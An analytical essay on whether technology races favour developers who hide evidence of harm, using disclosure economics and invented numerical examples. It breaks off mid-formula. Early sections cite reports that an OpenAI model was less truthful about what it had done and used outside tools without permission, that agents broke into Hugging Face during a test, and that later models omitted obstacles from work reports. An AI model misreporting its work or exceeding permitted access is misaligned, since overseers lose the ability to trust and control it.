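# Do technology races favour developers who conceal evidence of harm?

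## What would it mean for a race to select for concealment?

A technology race is a contest in which the first or leading developer gets much more of the reward than the others. Companies have raced to build medicines, aircraft, self-driving cars and general-purpose AI models. Some learn shortly before or after release that their product can hurt people. Most writing about such races is about how they affect product safety. A narrower question is whether a developer that hides evidence of harm tends to beat one that discloses it, or whether hidden evidence tends to come out and hurt the developer more than hiding it helped.

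OpenAI faced a choice of this kind in September 2026, when it was days or weeks from releasing a model named GPT-6.1 Astra. According to Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*, a Wall Street Journal report, internal tests showed that the model was less truthful with users than its predecessor about what it had and had not done. It was also more likely to press on with tasks without asking permission, at times using outside tools and services even where that might be unsafe. The model had harmed nobody, but earlier that summer hundreds of OpenAI's agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) had broken into the AI company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test. A day before its yearly conference for software developers, whom its rival Anthropic was also courting, OpenAI announced that it would not release the model. A successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out nearly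 two months later, days before Anthropic's stock-market debut, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026).

A developer with the same test results could instead release the model and publish the results, keep them private, or publish a summary that omits the worst parts. It could also have called off the tests before they showed anything. An outsider might be unable to tell these choices apart on launch day, but a race may encourage one of them without encouraging the rest.

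### What counts as a race

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, call a competition to develop a technology a race when the largest reward goes to the first company. They add that AI may be a perpetual race, in which companies compete to stay ahead and the competition never ends. In both cases, the smaller the gap between the rewards for first and second place, the less a developer loses by stopping to fix a fault. Askell and colleagues concede that this gap may be small, since latecomers can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes, and they present their analysis as a study of the more pessimistic scenarios.

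The law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026) go further in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, arguing that AI has no finish line and that knowledge leaks too fast for a lead to last. OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024, and the Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable model, R1, four months later. Arbel and Tokson mainly dispute the idea of a race between the United States and China, but they make the same point about companies, arguing that AI products have few network effects (the pull a product gains from having many users), so customers can switch.

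If they are right, the reward for hiding a danger shrinks along with the reward for leading. Some reward may remain, because four months may be long enough to sign customers and raise money. Arbel and Tokson also suggest that believing in a race can make developers act as if they were in one. Developers act on the prize they expect, so a mistaken belief in a large prize is enough to tempt one of them to hide a finding. But developers who hide findings will end up ahead because of it only if being early is a real advantage.

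### What counts as concealment

A developer conceals evidence of harm when it has that evidence and knowingly keeps it from people who would act on it, such as a regulator who could order a recall or a customer who would stop using the product. The developer can do this by silence, delay, omission or falsehood.

A developer can therefore release a risky product without concealing its risks. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reports that OpenAI published a safety document with GPT-6.2 Astra and the lighter GPT-6.2 Sol. According to the document, both models leave the obstacles they met out of their work reports more often than before, and in early tests they were worse than GPT-6 Astra at resisting attempts to get round their rules. OpenAI told its customers about both faults, though one may think it should have waited longer to release the models.

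Delay is harder to judge, because a company with many incidents has to write up some before others. *OpenAI scraps release of newest AI model over safety concerns* (News, 2026) reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, conceded in September 2026 that the company had been slower to disclose incidents than it would have liked, and said that it was setting priorities by severity. Holding a finished report until after a launch is concealment, but having an honest backlog is not. Once the dates of the incidents are known, outsiders can check whether the worst ones were reported early, as they should be if the company sorts by severity.

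A summary can mislead without containing a false sentence. Suppose a company correctly tells a regulator that its delivery robot stopped safely in 970 of 1,000 trials, but leaves out that 28 of the 30 failures involved small children. The company has this evidence and knows what the regulator would do with it, so this is concealment by omission. It may work better than a lie because nothing in the summary could be proved false in court.

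If a developer never began a study, it has no evidence to hide, so how we classify the omission depends on the reason for it. Skipping the study to have nothing to disclose is wilful ignorance, while skipping it to save three weeks is corner-cutting, which means spending less on safety to go faster, whether or not the developer hides anything. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes this kind of corner-cutting, warning that developers often cut short planned safety evaluations after a rival's announcement. Stopping the same evaluation because the early numbers looked bad would be wilful ignorance, and also concealment if the developer then withheld those numbers.

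Much of the literature on AI races is about corner-cutting. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, describes competitive dynamics in which developers move fast for advantage and so become more likely to release unsafe and error-prone systems. Askell and colleagues likewise describe a "race to the bottom" in which one company cuts safety spending to gain speed and the others follow to keep up. Neither argument is about concealment. Companies can cut corners without hiding it, and a large, careful safety team gives a company more findings that it could hide.

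Some findings should stay private for a while. When the security firm Irregular tested GPT-6.2 Astra, the model found and exploited unknown flaws in widely used software, including one that let a malicious app read private data on a popular mobile operating system. Infobae reports that those flaws are going through responsible disclosure, the practice of telling the software's maker privately so that it can repair a flaw before attackers learn of it. This informs the party that can act on the finding, whereas a developer that told nobody and cited the danger of attackers would be concealing it. A developer can also disclose information to a government, whether or not it tells customers. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that, according to a White House official, OpenAI voluntarily told the administration about its plan to delay the first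 Astra model.

Companies in a race also keep ordinary commercial secrets that have nothing to do with harm. *Dynamic R&D Competition under Uncertainty and Strategic Disclosure* (2016) models firms that may hide a success, such as solving the first stage of a problem, because news of it would help the rival. But a report on how a product fails often reveals how the product works, so a developer can give commercial reasons for withholding a safety finding and may even partly believe them.

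### Why the date of the discovery matters

Late discovery means finding evidence that a product is dangerous shortly before or after release, when the developer has spent most of its budget. Dropping the product then means a bigger loss, because there is less spending left to save. In an invented example, a product takes twelve months to build at $10 million a month. Coming first brings in $200 million and coming second $50 million, and the developer expects to come first. If it learns at the end of month two that the product is dangerous, dropping it gives up $200 million in revenue but saves the remaining $100 million in spending, for a net loss of $100 million. If it learns this at the end of month twelve, there is nothing left to save, and it loses the full $200 million. Money already spent doesn't enter either calculation, so even a developer that ignores sunk costs has twice as much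 to lose from the late decision. A developer that takes them into account will find that decision harder still.

Repairs also take longer as the project goes on. In month two, the engineers may need two weeks to change the design, and they have ten months to make up the lost time. In month twelve, the same fault may take three months to fix. If a rival is one month behind, that delay lets the rival finish first and cuts the developer's payoff from $200 million to $50 million.

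In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) reports an example of early action from an Anthropic spokesperson, who said the company had delayed pretraining, the first stage of building a model, to allow for more security work. Such a delay slows development, but the developer has no finished product to give up, whereas OpenAI had one when it held back GPT-6.1 Astra. A record of acting on early warnings is therefore weak evidence of how a developer will treat a late one. A scrupulous developer discloses a danger it has found even when hiding it would be to its advantage, and early findings seldom test this.

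### Four claims that sound alike

People who say that races breed dishonesty may mean different things. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) discusses the race to build AI far more capable than any human. It warns that fear of a rival's lead could drive otherwise responsible actors to cut corners, which is a claim about how a race changes people. It also warns that those willing to disregard safety may build it first, which is a claim about who wins and could be true even if the race changed nobody. Both warnings concern recklessness, but each has a counterpart for concealment. Two further claims concern who joins a race and who rises within a company.

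The incentive claim is that a close race gives every developer an incentive to hide evidence of harm, including those that would disclose it under weaker competition. It would be supported if the same developer disclosed similar findings less fully or later when a rival was close. It would count against the claim if disclosure did not change with the rival's distance, or if it became fuller as the rival got closer, perhaps because a close rival is also a likely source of exposure (hidden evidence becoming known through an accident, a leak, an audit or an investigation). Economists also have a general argument against the incentive to hide, known as unravelling. Buyers treat silence as bad news, so the developers with the best results disclose first, then the next best, until everyone does.

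Experiments can test the incentive claim directly. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) relates participants' choices between safe and unsafe development to their opponent's last move and their own place in the race. But "unsafe" there means a risky way to gain speed, so the experiment concerns corner-cutting. To study concealment, researchers would have to give participants bad news privately and record who passes it on.

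A race can select for concealment even if no developer is tempted to change its behaviour. Imagine 100 races, each between a scrupulous developer and an equally skilled concealer, and suppose that each developer has a 30 per cent chance of discovering evidence of harm late in the race. The scrupulous developer stops to deal with what it finds and loses, while the concealer releases regardless. The concealer therefore wins the roughly 30 races in which the scrupulous developer finds something. The two split the other 70 evenly, which gives the concealer 65 wins and the scrupulous developer 35. This calculation assumes that nothing the concealer hides comes out in time to cost it a win. With enough exposure, the advantage would pass to the scrupulous developer.

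Selection also requires developers to differ from one another. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* cites a 2020 study that counted 72 research programmes on artificial general intelligence in 37 countries, several of them run by actors who dismissed safety concerns. Developers therefore differ in their attitudes to safety, and they seem just as likely to differ in honesty. To support the selection claim, a researcher would have to measure honesty before the race and then find that less honest developers finished in front more often than more honest competitors with equal skill and money. If the less honest developers dropped out sooner or finished no better than the others, that would count against the claim. Comparing winners with losers only after the race would not test it, because leading may itself make a company secretive.

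A race might also attract people who were already willing to hide things. Axios' *In AI arms race, ethics may be the first casualty*, from early 2023, comes close to this entry claim. It explains that OpenAI, then a small company, launched ChatGPT while Google and Meta held back similar systems because a newcomer had less money and reputation to lose. This shows how a race can favour entrants that care less about a scandal, but not that those entrants are dishonest. (The article also predicted that pressure would erode the large companies' restraint, which is an incentive claim.) The entry claim would gain support if people who joined a field after its prizes grew had been less honest in earlier work than those already there, or than people who chose a similar field without a race. Finding no difference would count against it, as would finding that the newcomers had been more honest. The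 second result is possible because a dangerous technology also attracts people who want to make it safe. The field would also change if scrupulous staff left, so departures need studying too.

Selection can also happen inside the firm, if companies in a race promote people who keep bad news to themselves. The test is whether employees who raised a danger late in development are promoted more slowly than colleagues with equal records, and whether the gap widens as a rival closes in. If the gap were just as wide at companies with no close rival, the race would have little to do with it. Employees' impressions cannot settle the question, because different causes could produce the same complaint. Staff at Anthropic and OpenAI told Mills that they fear executives will choose profits over safety, and several felt that executives had lost touch with how severe the risks are. Executives may have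 changed under pressure, the companies may have promoted people who were never troubled by such risks, or warnings may not be reaching the top.

The remedy depends on which claim is true. If the race tempts everyone, replacing the managers achieves little, because the new ones will face the same temptation. A safe harbour, a rule that spares or reduces punishment for those who report a problem themselves, might do more. If the race instead favours people who would hide a danger under almost any rules, reducing the penalty will persuade few of them to report it, and catching them before they win is more likely to work.

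### The cases nobody sees

Successful concealment leaves no public record. Suppose 100 developers hide a danger, and accidents, leaks and investigations expose 20 of them. A historian who collects known cases of concealment will find 20, all of which ended in exposure, and may conclude that concealment always fails. But the historian would find the same 20 cases if only those 20 developers had hidden anything. We therefore cannot tell from the known cases how common concealment is or how often it benefits the developer, and we need to know both to answer whether races favour it.

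The 20 are also unlikely to be typical. Concealment is easier to discover when the harm is large and sudden, when many employees knew, or when someone was careless with email. A developer that hid a slow, scattered harm known to three people is probably among the missing 80.

Counting the incidents that companies publish creates another problem, because a company that looks hard for faults and reports them will have a longer list than one that does neither. Even an announced decision can be hard to count. Mint wrote that OpenAI had scrapped GPT-6.1 Astra, while NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026) called it a delay. According to Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026), OpenAI's own November document described a postponement to meet safety criteria. A researcher counting products that companies gave up for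 safety would have to decide whether to include this one.

Rivals, journalists and regulators also look harder for concealed evidence in a crowded race than in a quiet market. If more cases are exposed as competition intensifies, developers may be hiding more, or more people may be looking. Laboratory experiments avoid this problem because the experimenter knows what each participant saw, but the stakes are small. Outside the laboratory, random inspection comes closest to solving it, because inspectors who choose companies at random will at least visit those that hide evidence well as often as those that hide it badly.

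## When does it pay to hide a danger found late?

If the unravelling argument is right, hiding bad news should rarely work, because buyers will assume the worst of a silent seller. Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (1981) and Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) set out the argument.

### Why silence should fail

Suppose five developers sell similar products that differ in safety. A fully informed buyer would pay 100 for the safest and 80, 60, 40 and 20 for the others. Each developer knows what its own product is worth, while buyers know the five values but not which product has which. If all five developers stay silent, buyers pay the average, 60. The developers at 100 and 80 can get more than that by publishing their results, so they do. Buyers can now tell that the remaining products are worth 60, 40 or 20, so they offer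 40 for any of them, and the developer at 60 publishes too. The last two products are worth 30 on average, so the developer at 40 also publishes. Buyers then know that the one remaining product is worth 20, even though its developer has published nothing.

Grossman showed that the argument works even with a single seller, which matters for races because the first company to market may have no competitor for a while. In his example, a seller offers boxes that hold up to 100 apples. The seller may keep quiet or be vague but cannot lie, because buyers can count the apples after the sale. If the seller writes "at least six" on a box, a sensible buyer concludes that it holds exactly six, since a seller with seven would have written seven. Grossman chose a seller whose customers have no experience of the product and will never come back, because such a seller has the most to gain from misleading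 them, but even this seller ends up disclosing everything.

Milgrom proved that a salesman who can withhold any of his data about a product, but cannot falsify it, gains nothing by withholding anything that matters. The salesman could always report everything, so he will withhold data only if this leaves the buyer's estimate of the product's quality at least as high as a full report would. The buyer's estimate is therefore never too low. But a rational buyer who understands the salesman's motives is right on average, so the estimate can never be too high either.

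Dranove and Jin (2010), in *Quality Disclosure and Certification*, list eight assumptions behind this result, including that sellers know the quality of their own products, that disclosure costs nothing and that customers draw the right conclusion from silence. Several of these assumptions can fail at once when a developer finds a danger late in a race.

### What lets a developer keep quiet

Buyers may not know whether a developer has any evidence of harm. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold information even when releasing it would not reduce their company's future earnings. One answer is that investors cannot tell a manager who is hiding bad news from one who has no news. Jung and Kwon (1988) developed this answer further in *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers*.

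The five-product example shows how much this can matter. Suppose that half of all developers have no evidence about their product's safety and cannot prove that they have none. Their products are worth 60 on average. A developer whose product is worth 20 can now keep quiet and pass for one of them, and so can a developer at 40. Buyers allow for this and pay about 51 for a silent product, which is the average of the uninformed developers' products and the two bad ones, weighted by how common each is. Developers at 60 and above still publish. If only one developer in ten lacks evidence, a silent product fetches about 34, so the developer at 40 publishes and only the worst one hides. Hiding therefore pays better when it is more plausible that the developer knows nothing. (A developer can make the excuse true by never looking, which raises problems of its own.)

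Smith proves in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, a set of Stanford teaching slides, that only developers with worse than average news keep quiet in this kind of model. He thinks the model suits drug and biotechnology companies, whose trial results arrive at times that investors cannot predict. He is less sure that it suits earnings forecasts, because everyone knows that managers have some idea of their company's earnings. A danger found late is more like a drug trial result. Customers may expect a safety document on launch day and would notice if it were missing, but they cannot know whether an engineer has recently found something alarming.

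A developer can also admit that it has evidence but hide how much. *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019) considers traders who can leave out a run of poor returns by pretending to have a shorter record. A self-driving car company could likewise start its published record just after its worst month. Milgrom acknowledges that his proof assumes buyers can check the statement "I have reported everything I know", which outsiders can rarely do. He also considers a buyer who can take in only a few pieces of data. The salesman then reports the most favourable ones, and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst one reported. This buyer is still right on average but never learns how bad the missing data are.

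Later events sometimes reveal that a company was withholding information. Kwon's paper suggests that one sign is managers promptly publishing information that shows matters are less serious than feared, after investors learn some bad news from another source. Managers who can respond so quickly probably had the information already. A developer might reveal its concealment in the same way by releasing its own middling injury figures the day after a rival's crash, though by then it may have signed up its customers.

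Buyers may even have good reason to treat silence as good news. In *No news is good news*, a model of companies that face lawsuits for withholding information, investors punish silence when they expect companies to announce good news and reward it when they expect bad news. People seem to think about dangerous products in the second way. A driver who has heard of no recall assumes that the car is safe, and will usually be right as long as manufacturers recall most dangerous cars. But buyers can't tell a company that is hiding a danger from one that has nothing to report, so a lone concealer gains more from silence the more honest the rest of the industry is.

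Disclosure can also cost money. If publishing costs 15 in the five-product example, the process stops once the best three developers have published. The developer at 40 would keep only 25 if it published, so it does better to stay silent and collect 30. Disclosing a safety finding may mean paying for extra tests and lawyers, or helping rivals by publishing a detailed report.

Buyers cannot check some facts about safety even after the sale, and Grossman's remedy is a warranty. Few buyers can judge how well a factory has built a car, but anyone can see when it breaks down, so buyers will suspect a seller who refuses to insure them fully against breakdowns. This works only if the chance of a breakdown depends on the product alone, but often it also depends on how people use it. Brookings' *Risk perception, tort liability, and emerging technologies* describes a Los Angeles medical centre that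 disclosed in 2009 that it had given more than 200 patients up to eight times the normal dose of radiation in CT brain scans. The US Food and Drug Administration concluded that the scanners would not have caused overexposure if hospitals had followed the manufacturers' specifications. A warranty against overdoses would have made the manufacturers pay for the hospitals' mistakes, so even the maker of a good scanner might have refused to offer one.

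Buyers may not infer bad news from a company's silence, even when they could. *Failure of Unravelling Theory?* (2021) reports an experiment with 12,301 job applications that differed in what they told employers about the applicant's degree class. The theory predicts that employers will treat a missing class as the lowest possible one, but the results did not support this. Dranove and Jin suggest that patients similarly keep believing their own hospital is above average when it publishes no score. A company may also stay silent because it does not know which results its audience would dislike, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Silence is Safest* (2018). For example, a test showing that an AI model is very good at finding software flaws may appeal to a security company but alarm a regulator.

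Unravelling also relies on customers paying less for a product that might be dangerous, but the people it hurts may not be customers. If a delivery robot endangers pedestrians, the shops that rent it may hardly care, and the pedestrians aren't paying for it. Patients likewise received the radiation from the CT scanners that hospitals bought. Before the accidents, doctors tended to underestimate the doses and mainly asked manufacturers for sharper images and faster scans. After heavy press coverage, manufacturers' patent applications on radiation safety more than doubled relative to those on other radiation imaging technology, according to Brookings. Customers can thus come to demand safety for the people at risk, but here it took a public scandal to make them do so.

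Finally, unravelling starts only if one company discloses first. A company with fairly good results may keep them to itself if publishing them would frighten customers away from every product of that type. Dranove and Jin say this is why no cigarette manufacturer was keen to disclose the long-term harm of smoking, even though some cigarettes were less harmful than others. An AI developer that found a fault in a training method used across the industry would be in a similar position.

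### The late discoverer's choice

A developer that can keep a danger secret still has to weigh what it gains now against what it may lose later. In a simple illustration, hiding pays when

$$(p_c - p_d)V + D > qL + mH$$

The left side is the gain from hiding. $V$ is the value of the prize, $p_c$ is the chance of winning it after concealing the danger, and $p_d$ is the chance after disclosing it. $D$ is the direct cost of disclosure, such as further tests and repairs, which a concealer avoids. On the right, $q$ is the chance of exposure and $L is the developer's loss if exposed. $H$ is the extra harm that other people suffer because of the concealment, and $m$ is how much the developer cares about each unit of it, so $mH$ is how much that harm counts against hiding in the developer's own decision.

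Suppose the prize is worth 100, and the developer has a 60 per cent chance of winning if it hides the danger but only 30 per cent if it discloses, because the repairs take time. Disclosure costs 5 and exposure would cost 100. Hiding the danger raises the developer's expected winnings by 30 and saves the 5, a gain of 35 before any loss from exposure. A developer with no conscience will therefore hide the danger if the chance of exposure is below 35 per cent. The table shows how this limit changes if the developer puts a price of 20 on the harm, if bankruptcy caps its loss at 50, or if a close rival reduces its chance of winning after disclosure to 10 per cent.

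| Situation | Gain from hiding | Price of conscience | Loss from exposure | Hiding pays if the chance of exposure is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No conscience | 35 | 0 | 100 | below 35% |
| Some conscience | 35 | 20 | 100 | below 15% |
| No conscience, capped loss | 35 | 0 | 50 | below 70% |
| No conscience, close rival | 55 | 0 | 100 | below 55% |
| Some conscience, capped loss | 35 | 20 | 50 | below 30% |
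| Some conscience, close rival | 55 | 20 | 100 | below 35% |
| No conscience, close rival, capped loss | 55 | 0 | 50 | anything, even 100% |

These combinations matter more than the single changes. A developer with some conscience and a close rival hides under the same conditions as a developer with no conscience and a more distant rival. If a developer has a close rival and its loss is capped, better detection alone will not make it disclose, because it gains 55 by hiding and can lose only 50.

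In the table, when the chance of exposure is 25 per cent and there is no close rival, hiding a danger brings in 35 and costs 25 in expected losses. A scrupulous developer, which values a clear conscience at 20, discloses anyway and gives up an expected profit of 10. When the chance of exposure is 50 per cent, scrupulous and unscrupulous developers both disclose, so an outsider can't tell which kind a developer is.

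The numbers are invented, and the chance of exposure is probably the hardest to estimate in practice. But the developer acts on its own estimate. An executive who overrates the company's ability to keep a secret will hide dangers even when the company doesn't benefit, and one who has just watched a rival's secret come out may be too cautious about hiding them.

Hiding a danger also becomes more attractive the later exposure is likely to come. If exposure is likely only after ten years, and the developer discounts the future at 10 per cent a year, a loss of 100 counts as about 39 today. Hiding then pays unless the chance of exposure is above 91 per cent. Slow harms, such as a disease that takes years to develop, are therefore much more tempting to hide than a fault that causes crashes in the first month. An executive who expects to leave before the harm is exposed may not count the loss at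 all.

The direct cost of disclosure can also be negative, meaning that the developer gains by disclosing. Smith notes that managers often disclose bad news, and more often than the standard models can explain. They may want a reputation for being forthcoming, or they may fear a lawsuit if they wait. *Random Disclosure Costs* (2026) models companies that each know privately what they would lose or gain by disclosing. In the model, outsiders' uncertainty about this can lead companies to disclose unfavourable news systematically. If candour won the developer in the example goodwill worth 25 after all costs, its gain from hiding would fall from 35 to 5. Hiding would then be worthwhile only if the developer were at least 95 per cent sure of keeping the secret.

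### Money already spent

The inequality has no term for what the developer has already spent. Suppose it has spent 80 on the product. If it hides the danger, it can expect to win 60, minus the 80 and any loss from exposure. If it discloses the danger, it can expect to win 30, minus the 80 and the 5 that disclosure costs. Subtracting 80 from both totals doesn't change which one is larger.

People do not always reason this way. They sometimes persist with a failing project because of what they have already put into it, which psychologists call escalation of commitment. An executive who approved the 80 may have to explain to the board why the company has nothing to show for it, and launching the product at least postpones this. Engineers who have worked on the product for two years may look harder for flaws in a bad test result than in a good one. If avoiding cancellation is worth an extra 10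 to whoever makes the decision, hiding the danger becomes attractive up to a 45 per cent chance of exposure instead of 35.

Past spending can also matter for a less foolish reason if the developer borrowed the money. Suppose the company owes the 80 to a bank and has no other assets. If it wins the prize of 100, the owners keep 20, and if it loses, the company defaults and they get nothing. Disclosure would give them a 30 per cent chance of keeping 15, which is worth 4.5. Hiding the danger would give them a 60 per cent chance of keeping 20, which is worth 12 if nobody finds out. Exposure would leave them with nothing, but they would bear only 20 of the 100 it costs. Hiding therefore pays for these owners up to a 62.5 per cent chance of exposure. They have this incentive because they still owe the debt, and a rival that had spent 80 from its own savings would not share it.

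### When the company cannot pay for the harm

Even without debt, a company's owners can usually lose no more than the company is worth. A large manufacturer can pay for a great deal of harm. General Motors, for example, paid about $2.5 billion in penalties and settlements over faulty ignition switches linked to 124 deaths (Galasso and Luo, 2019, *Punishing Robots*). By contrast, Vitek, a leading maker of jaw implants, filed for bankruptcy in 1990 after its products failed in the late 1980s and large numbers of patients sued.

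The patients then sued DuPont, a much richer company that had supplied Vitek with material. DuPont had earned only a few thousand dollars from the implants. It won every case, but the litigation took ten years and cost it more than $40 million. Galasso and Luo describe the failures as unexpected, so this is not a case of concealment. But it shows that others bear the cost when the maker of a new product cannot pay. Brookings warns that makers of emerging technologies are often small and likely to go bankrupt, as Vitek did.

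The owners of a company worth 50 lose the same amount whether it causes 50 of harm or 5,000. The gap between the penalty and the damage therefore widens as the danger grows, and a developer that considers only its owners' interests has no more reason to disclose a catastrophic fault than one just large enough to bankrupt it. Personal penalties, such as prison or the loss of a career, are an exception because executives still face them if the company goes bankrupt.

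Winning the race, however, raises the cap on what a developer can lose. A start-up might be worth 50 when it decides to hide a danger and 500 by the time a journalist finds out, so it should consider what it would lose as the winner. Larger companies do seem to respond to what they have at stake. After the CT scandal, the largest manufacturers were the fastest to introduce scanners that needed much less radiation, which Brookings attributes partly to their greater exposure to liability and loss of reputation. The cap is therefore most dangerous when a developer expects to stay small, or when its product could do more damage than even a successful company could pay for.

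A larger penalty can lead to less disclosure. *Damages and Materiality* (2024) discusses a 2017 model by Dye in which a seller that withheld bad news must later compensate buyers for what they overpaid. Buyers who expect this compensation worry less about the seller's silence and pay more for the asset, which makes silence more profitable. The simple calculation treats the developer's gain from hiding as fixed, but raising $L$ in the inequality would also raise that gain.

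This seems less of a worry for physical dangers than for financial ones. A refund can fully protect an investor who paid too much for a share, but few people would buy a dangerous car because they expected to win a lawsuit after a crash, and pedestrians have no say in the purchase. *Damages and Materiality* also describes how a loss of reputation can have the opposite effect, leading sellers to disclose good news and very bad news but hide anything in between. If technology developers behave this way, they will announce good results and dramatic faults but leave out moderate dangers.

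### Later products, insiders and a ruined prize

Developers usually face this choice more than once. If a developer hides ten dangers, each with an independent 20 per cent chance of exposure, the chance that at least one is exposed is 89 per cent. Investigators who find one are also likely to look for others. If a developer has a record of disclosing problems, customers have some reason to feel safer when it reports none. Both effects favour disclosure, and they are strongest when companies expect to compete for many years. They are weaker when a single victory will settle the race for good, because the winner will then depend much less on other people's trust.

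The inequality also treats the developer as one person, when several people usually know about a late finding. Suppose each insider independently has a 2 per cent chance of talking. The chance that at least one talks is about 6 per cent with three insiders and 36 per cent with 22, which is just above the level at which hiding stops paying in the basic example. A large company might therefore find concealment harder than a small one. But insiders influence each other and share the same managers, so their choices are not independent. They may all keep quiet out of loyalty or because they own shares in the company, or one resignation may persuade several others to speak. A developer can reduce the risk of a leak by telling fewer people, but then fewer people can help to repair the fault.

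Some dangers could destroy the prize. If a new kind of aircraft crashes repeatedly in its first year, passengers may refuse to fly in any aircraft of that kind. Suppose hiding the danger creates a 30 per cent chance that the whole market collapses. The concealer's expected winnings then fall from 60 to 42, which reduces its gain from hiding to 17, so hiding is worthwhile only if the chance of exposure is below 17 per cent. Self-interest therefore discourages developers from hiding the worst dangers, as long as disclosing them saves the market.

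Disclosure may not protect the market if a rival is about to sell a product with the same fault. Suppose the market would then face the same 30 per cent chance of collapse whatever the developer did. The developer's expected winnings after disclosure would also fall, from 30 to 21, and its gain from hiding the danger would rise to 26. But a rival that wants the market to survive has good reason to heed a warning, and a developer that tells itself disclosure would protect nobody is right only if the rival would ignore it.

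## Does a race reward not looking for harm?

A developer that never tests for a danger avoids having to keep evidence of it secret, possibly for years. Employees have no findings to leak, and a court that orders the company to hand over its files will find no report on the danger. Wilful ignorance also spares managers from having to lie, which some of them would refuse to do.

A developer that does not look for harm cannot advertise a clean result, and accidents may still reveal any danger. We can extend the earlier example to compare the options. The prize is worth 100, and the developer has a 60 per cent chance of winning it, or 30 per cent if it discloses a danger. Disclosing costs 5, while a hidden danger has a 25 per cent chance of being exposed, which would cost the developer 100.

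Now suppose the developer has not yet run the test, which costs 2 and has a 30 per cent chance of revealing a danger. If it skips the test and the product is dangerous, there is a 20 per cent chance that accidents reveal this, which would cost the developer 50. Both figures are lower than for a developer that conceals evidence, because there are no insiders to talk and nobody can prove that the developer knew.

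| Plan | Expected payoff if customers ignore test results | Expected payoff if a clean result raises the chance of winning to 75% |
|---|---|---|
| Skip the test | 57 | 57 |
| Test, and hide any danger | 50.5 | 61 |
| Test, and disclose any danger | 47.5 | 58 |

If customers ignore test results, every developer does best by not testing. An honest developer, which would disclose a danger, gains 9.5 by skipping the test, while a concealer, which would hide it, gains only 6.5. If customers reward a clean result, both developers test, but raising the test's cost from 2 to 4 would be enough to stop the honest one. It would then earn 56 by testing and 57 by not testing, while the concealer would keep testing and earn 59.

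Remaining ignorant of harm is more tempting to developers who will not lie than to those who will. A scrupulous developer would disclose any danger it found, so it may deliberately avoid looking for one.

### What a duty to disclose does to testing

A law that makes developers disclose what they find puts all of them in the scrupulous developer's position. Matthews and Postlewaite (1985), in *Quality Testing and Disclosure*, found that, paradoxically, a seller will fail to test and disclose only if disclosure is mandatory. In their model, testing is free. Without a duty to disclose, buyers assume the worst about silent sellers, and the resulting unravelling leads sellers to test and publish. If the law requires disclosure and everyone obeys, silence can only mean that the seller has not tested, so buyers no longer assume the worst.

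Less testing is sometimes better. Shavell (1994), in *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale*, concluded that sellers who are allowed to hide what they learn look for too much information, and that requiring them to disclose it is desirable. For example, suppose a house is worth 100 if the ground beneath it is dry and 60 if it is wet, with equal odds, and a survey costs 5. Nobody can do anything about the water, so a survey affects only the price. If sellers may hide bad surveys, those with dry ground show their reports and get 100. Buyers then suspect that the other houses are on wet ground, and pay about 60 for a house without a report. Every seller therefore pays for a survey, yet the average price is still 80, the same as if nobody had bought one. If sellers must disclose what they find, a house without a survey sells for 80, so nobody spends 5 on one.

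Now suppose that a buyer who knows about the water can prevent 20 of damage. A wet house is then worth 80 if a survey has found the water. A seller who must disclose can expect a price of 90 with a survey, which leaves her 85 after paying for it, compared with 80 without one. She hires the surveyor because the information is worth more than it costs and she receives its whole benefit through the price. Shavell also assumes that seller and buyer have the same beliefs before the survey.

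A developer late in a race usually suspects a problem before it runs the decisive test. Bar-Gill and Porat (2017), in *Disclosure Rules in Contract Law*, consider a seller who has lived in her house for ten years and suspects there is water beneath it. They find that when early warning would allow repairs, a duty to disclose discourages the very sellers who should investigate. By not hiring a surveyor, such a seller can pass for someone with a better house who also hasn't hired one. A developer whose engineers have noticed odd behaviour in early trials has a similar reason to skip the test that would settle the matter.

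Bar-Gill and Porat still favour mandatory disclosure in their basic model, because a seller who is free to hide bad results may find the water damage but won't tell the buyer, who then can't repair it. Voluntary disclosure can do better if the seller can make the repair before the sale. This exception matters for technology developers, because a company that finds a fault privately may fix it before release without telling anyone.

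### Testing dangerous products

*Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) compares mandatory and voluntary disclosure for products that can hurt their buyers. In its model, each firm sells a different product and does not know at first how much harm that product will do. The firm can find out at a cost that varies from firm to firm, and it can prove what it has found. Customers know the average harm from such products, but not whether a given firm has tested. The state can enforce a duty to disclose because it can issue subpoenas and compel testimony under oath. A private auditor lacks these powers, so a firm that has not tested cannot prove this to customers.

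Suppose the harm to each customer is either 2 or 6, with equal odds, and a firm earns a profit of $(10-h)^2/4$ when customers expect harm $h$. (A firm with no production costs earns this if demand falls linearly with price.) Testing would cost half of the firms 3 and the others 10. Without a duty to disclose, a firm that discovers the higher harm doesn't reveal it. Customers therefore expect a harm of about 4.7 from any firm that discloses nothing, rather than the average of 4.

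| Outcome for the firm, before the cost of testing | Duty to disclose | No duty to disclose |
|---|---|---|
| Profit if it tests and finds low harm | 16 | 16 |
| Profit if it tests and finds high harm | 4 | 7.1 |
| Profit if it does not test | 9 | 7.1 |
| Average gain from testing | 1 | 4.4 |

With a duty to disclose, nobody tests, because the gain of 1 is less than even the cheaper test costs. Without one, the firms that can test for 3 do so. The duty reduces the gain from testing both because a firm can no longer hide a bad result and because customers stop suspecting firms that haven't tested. In general, the gain from testing is

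$$E[\pi(h)]-\pi(E[h])$$

with a duty to disclose, and

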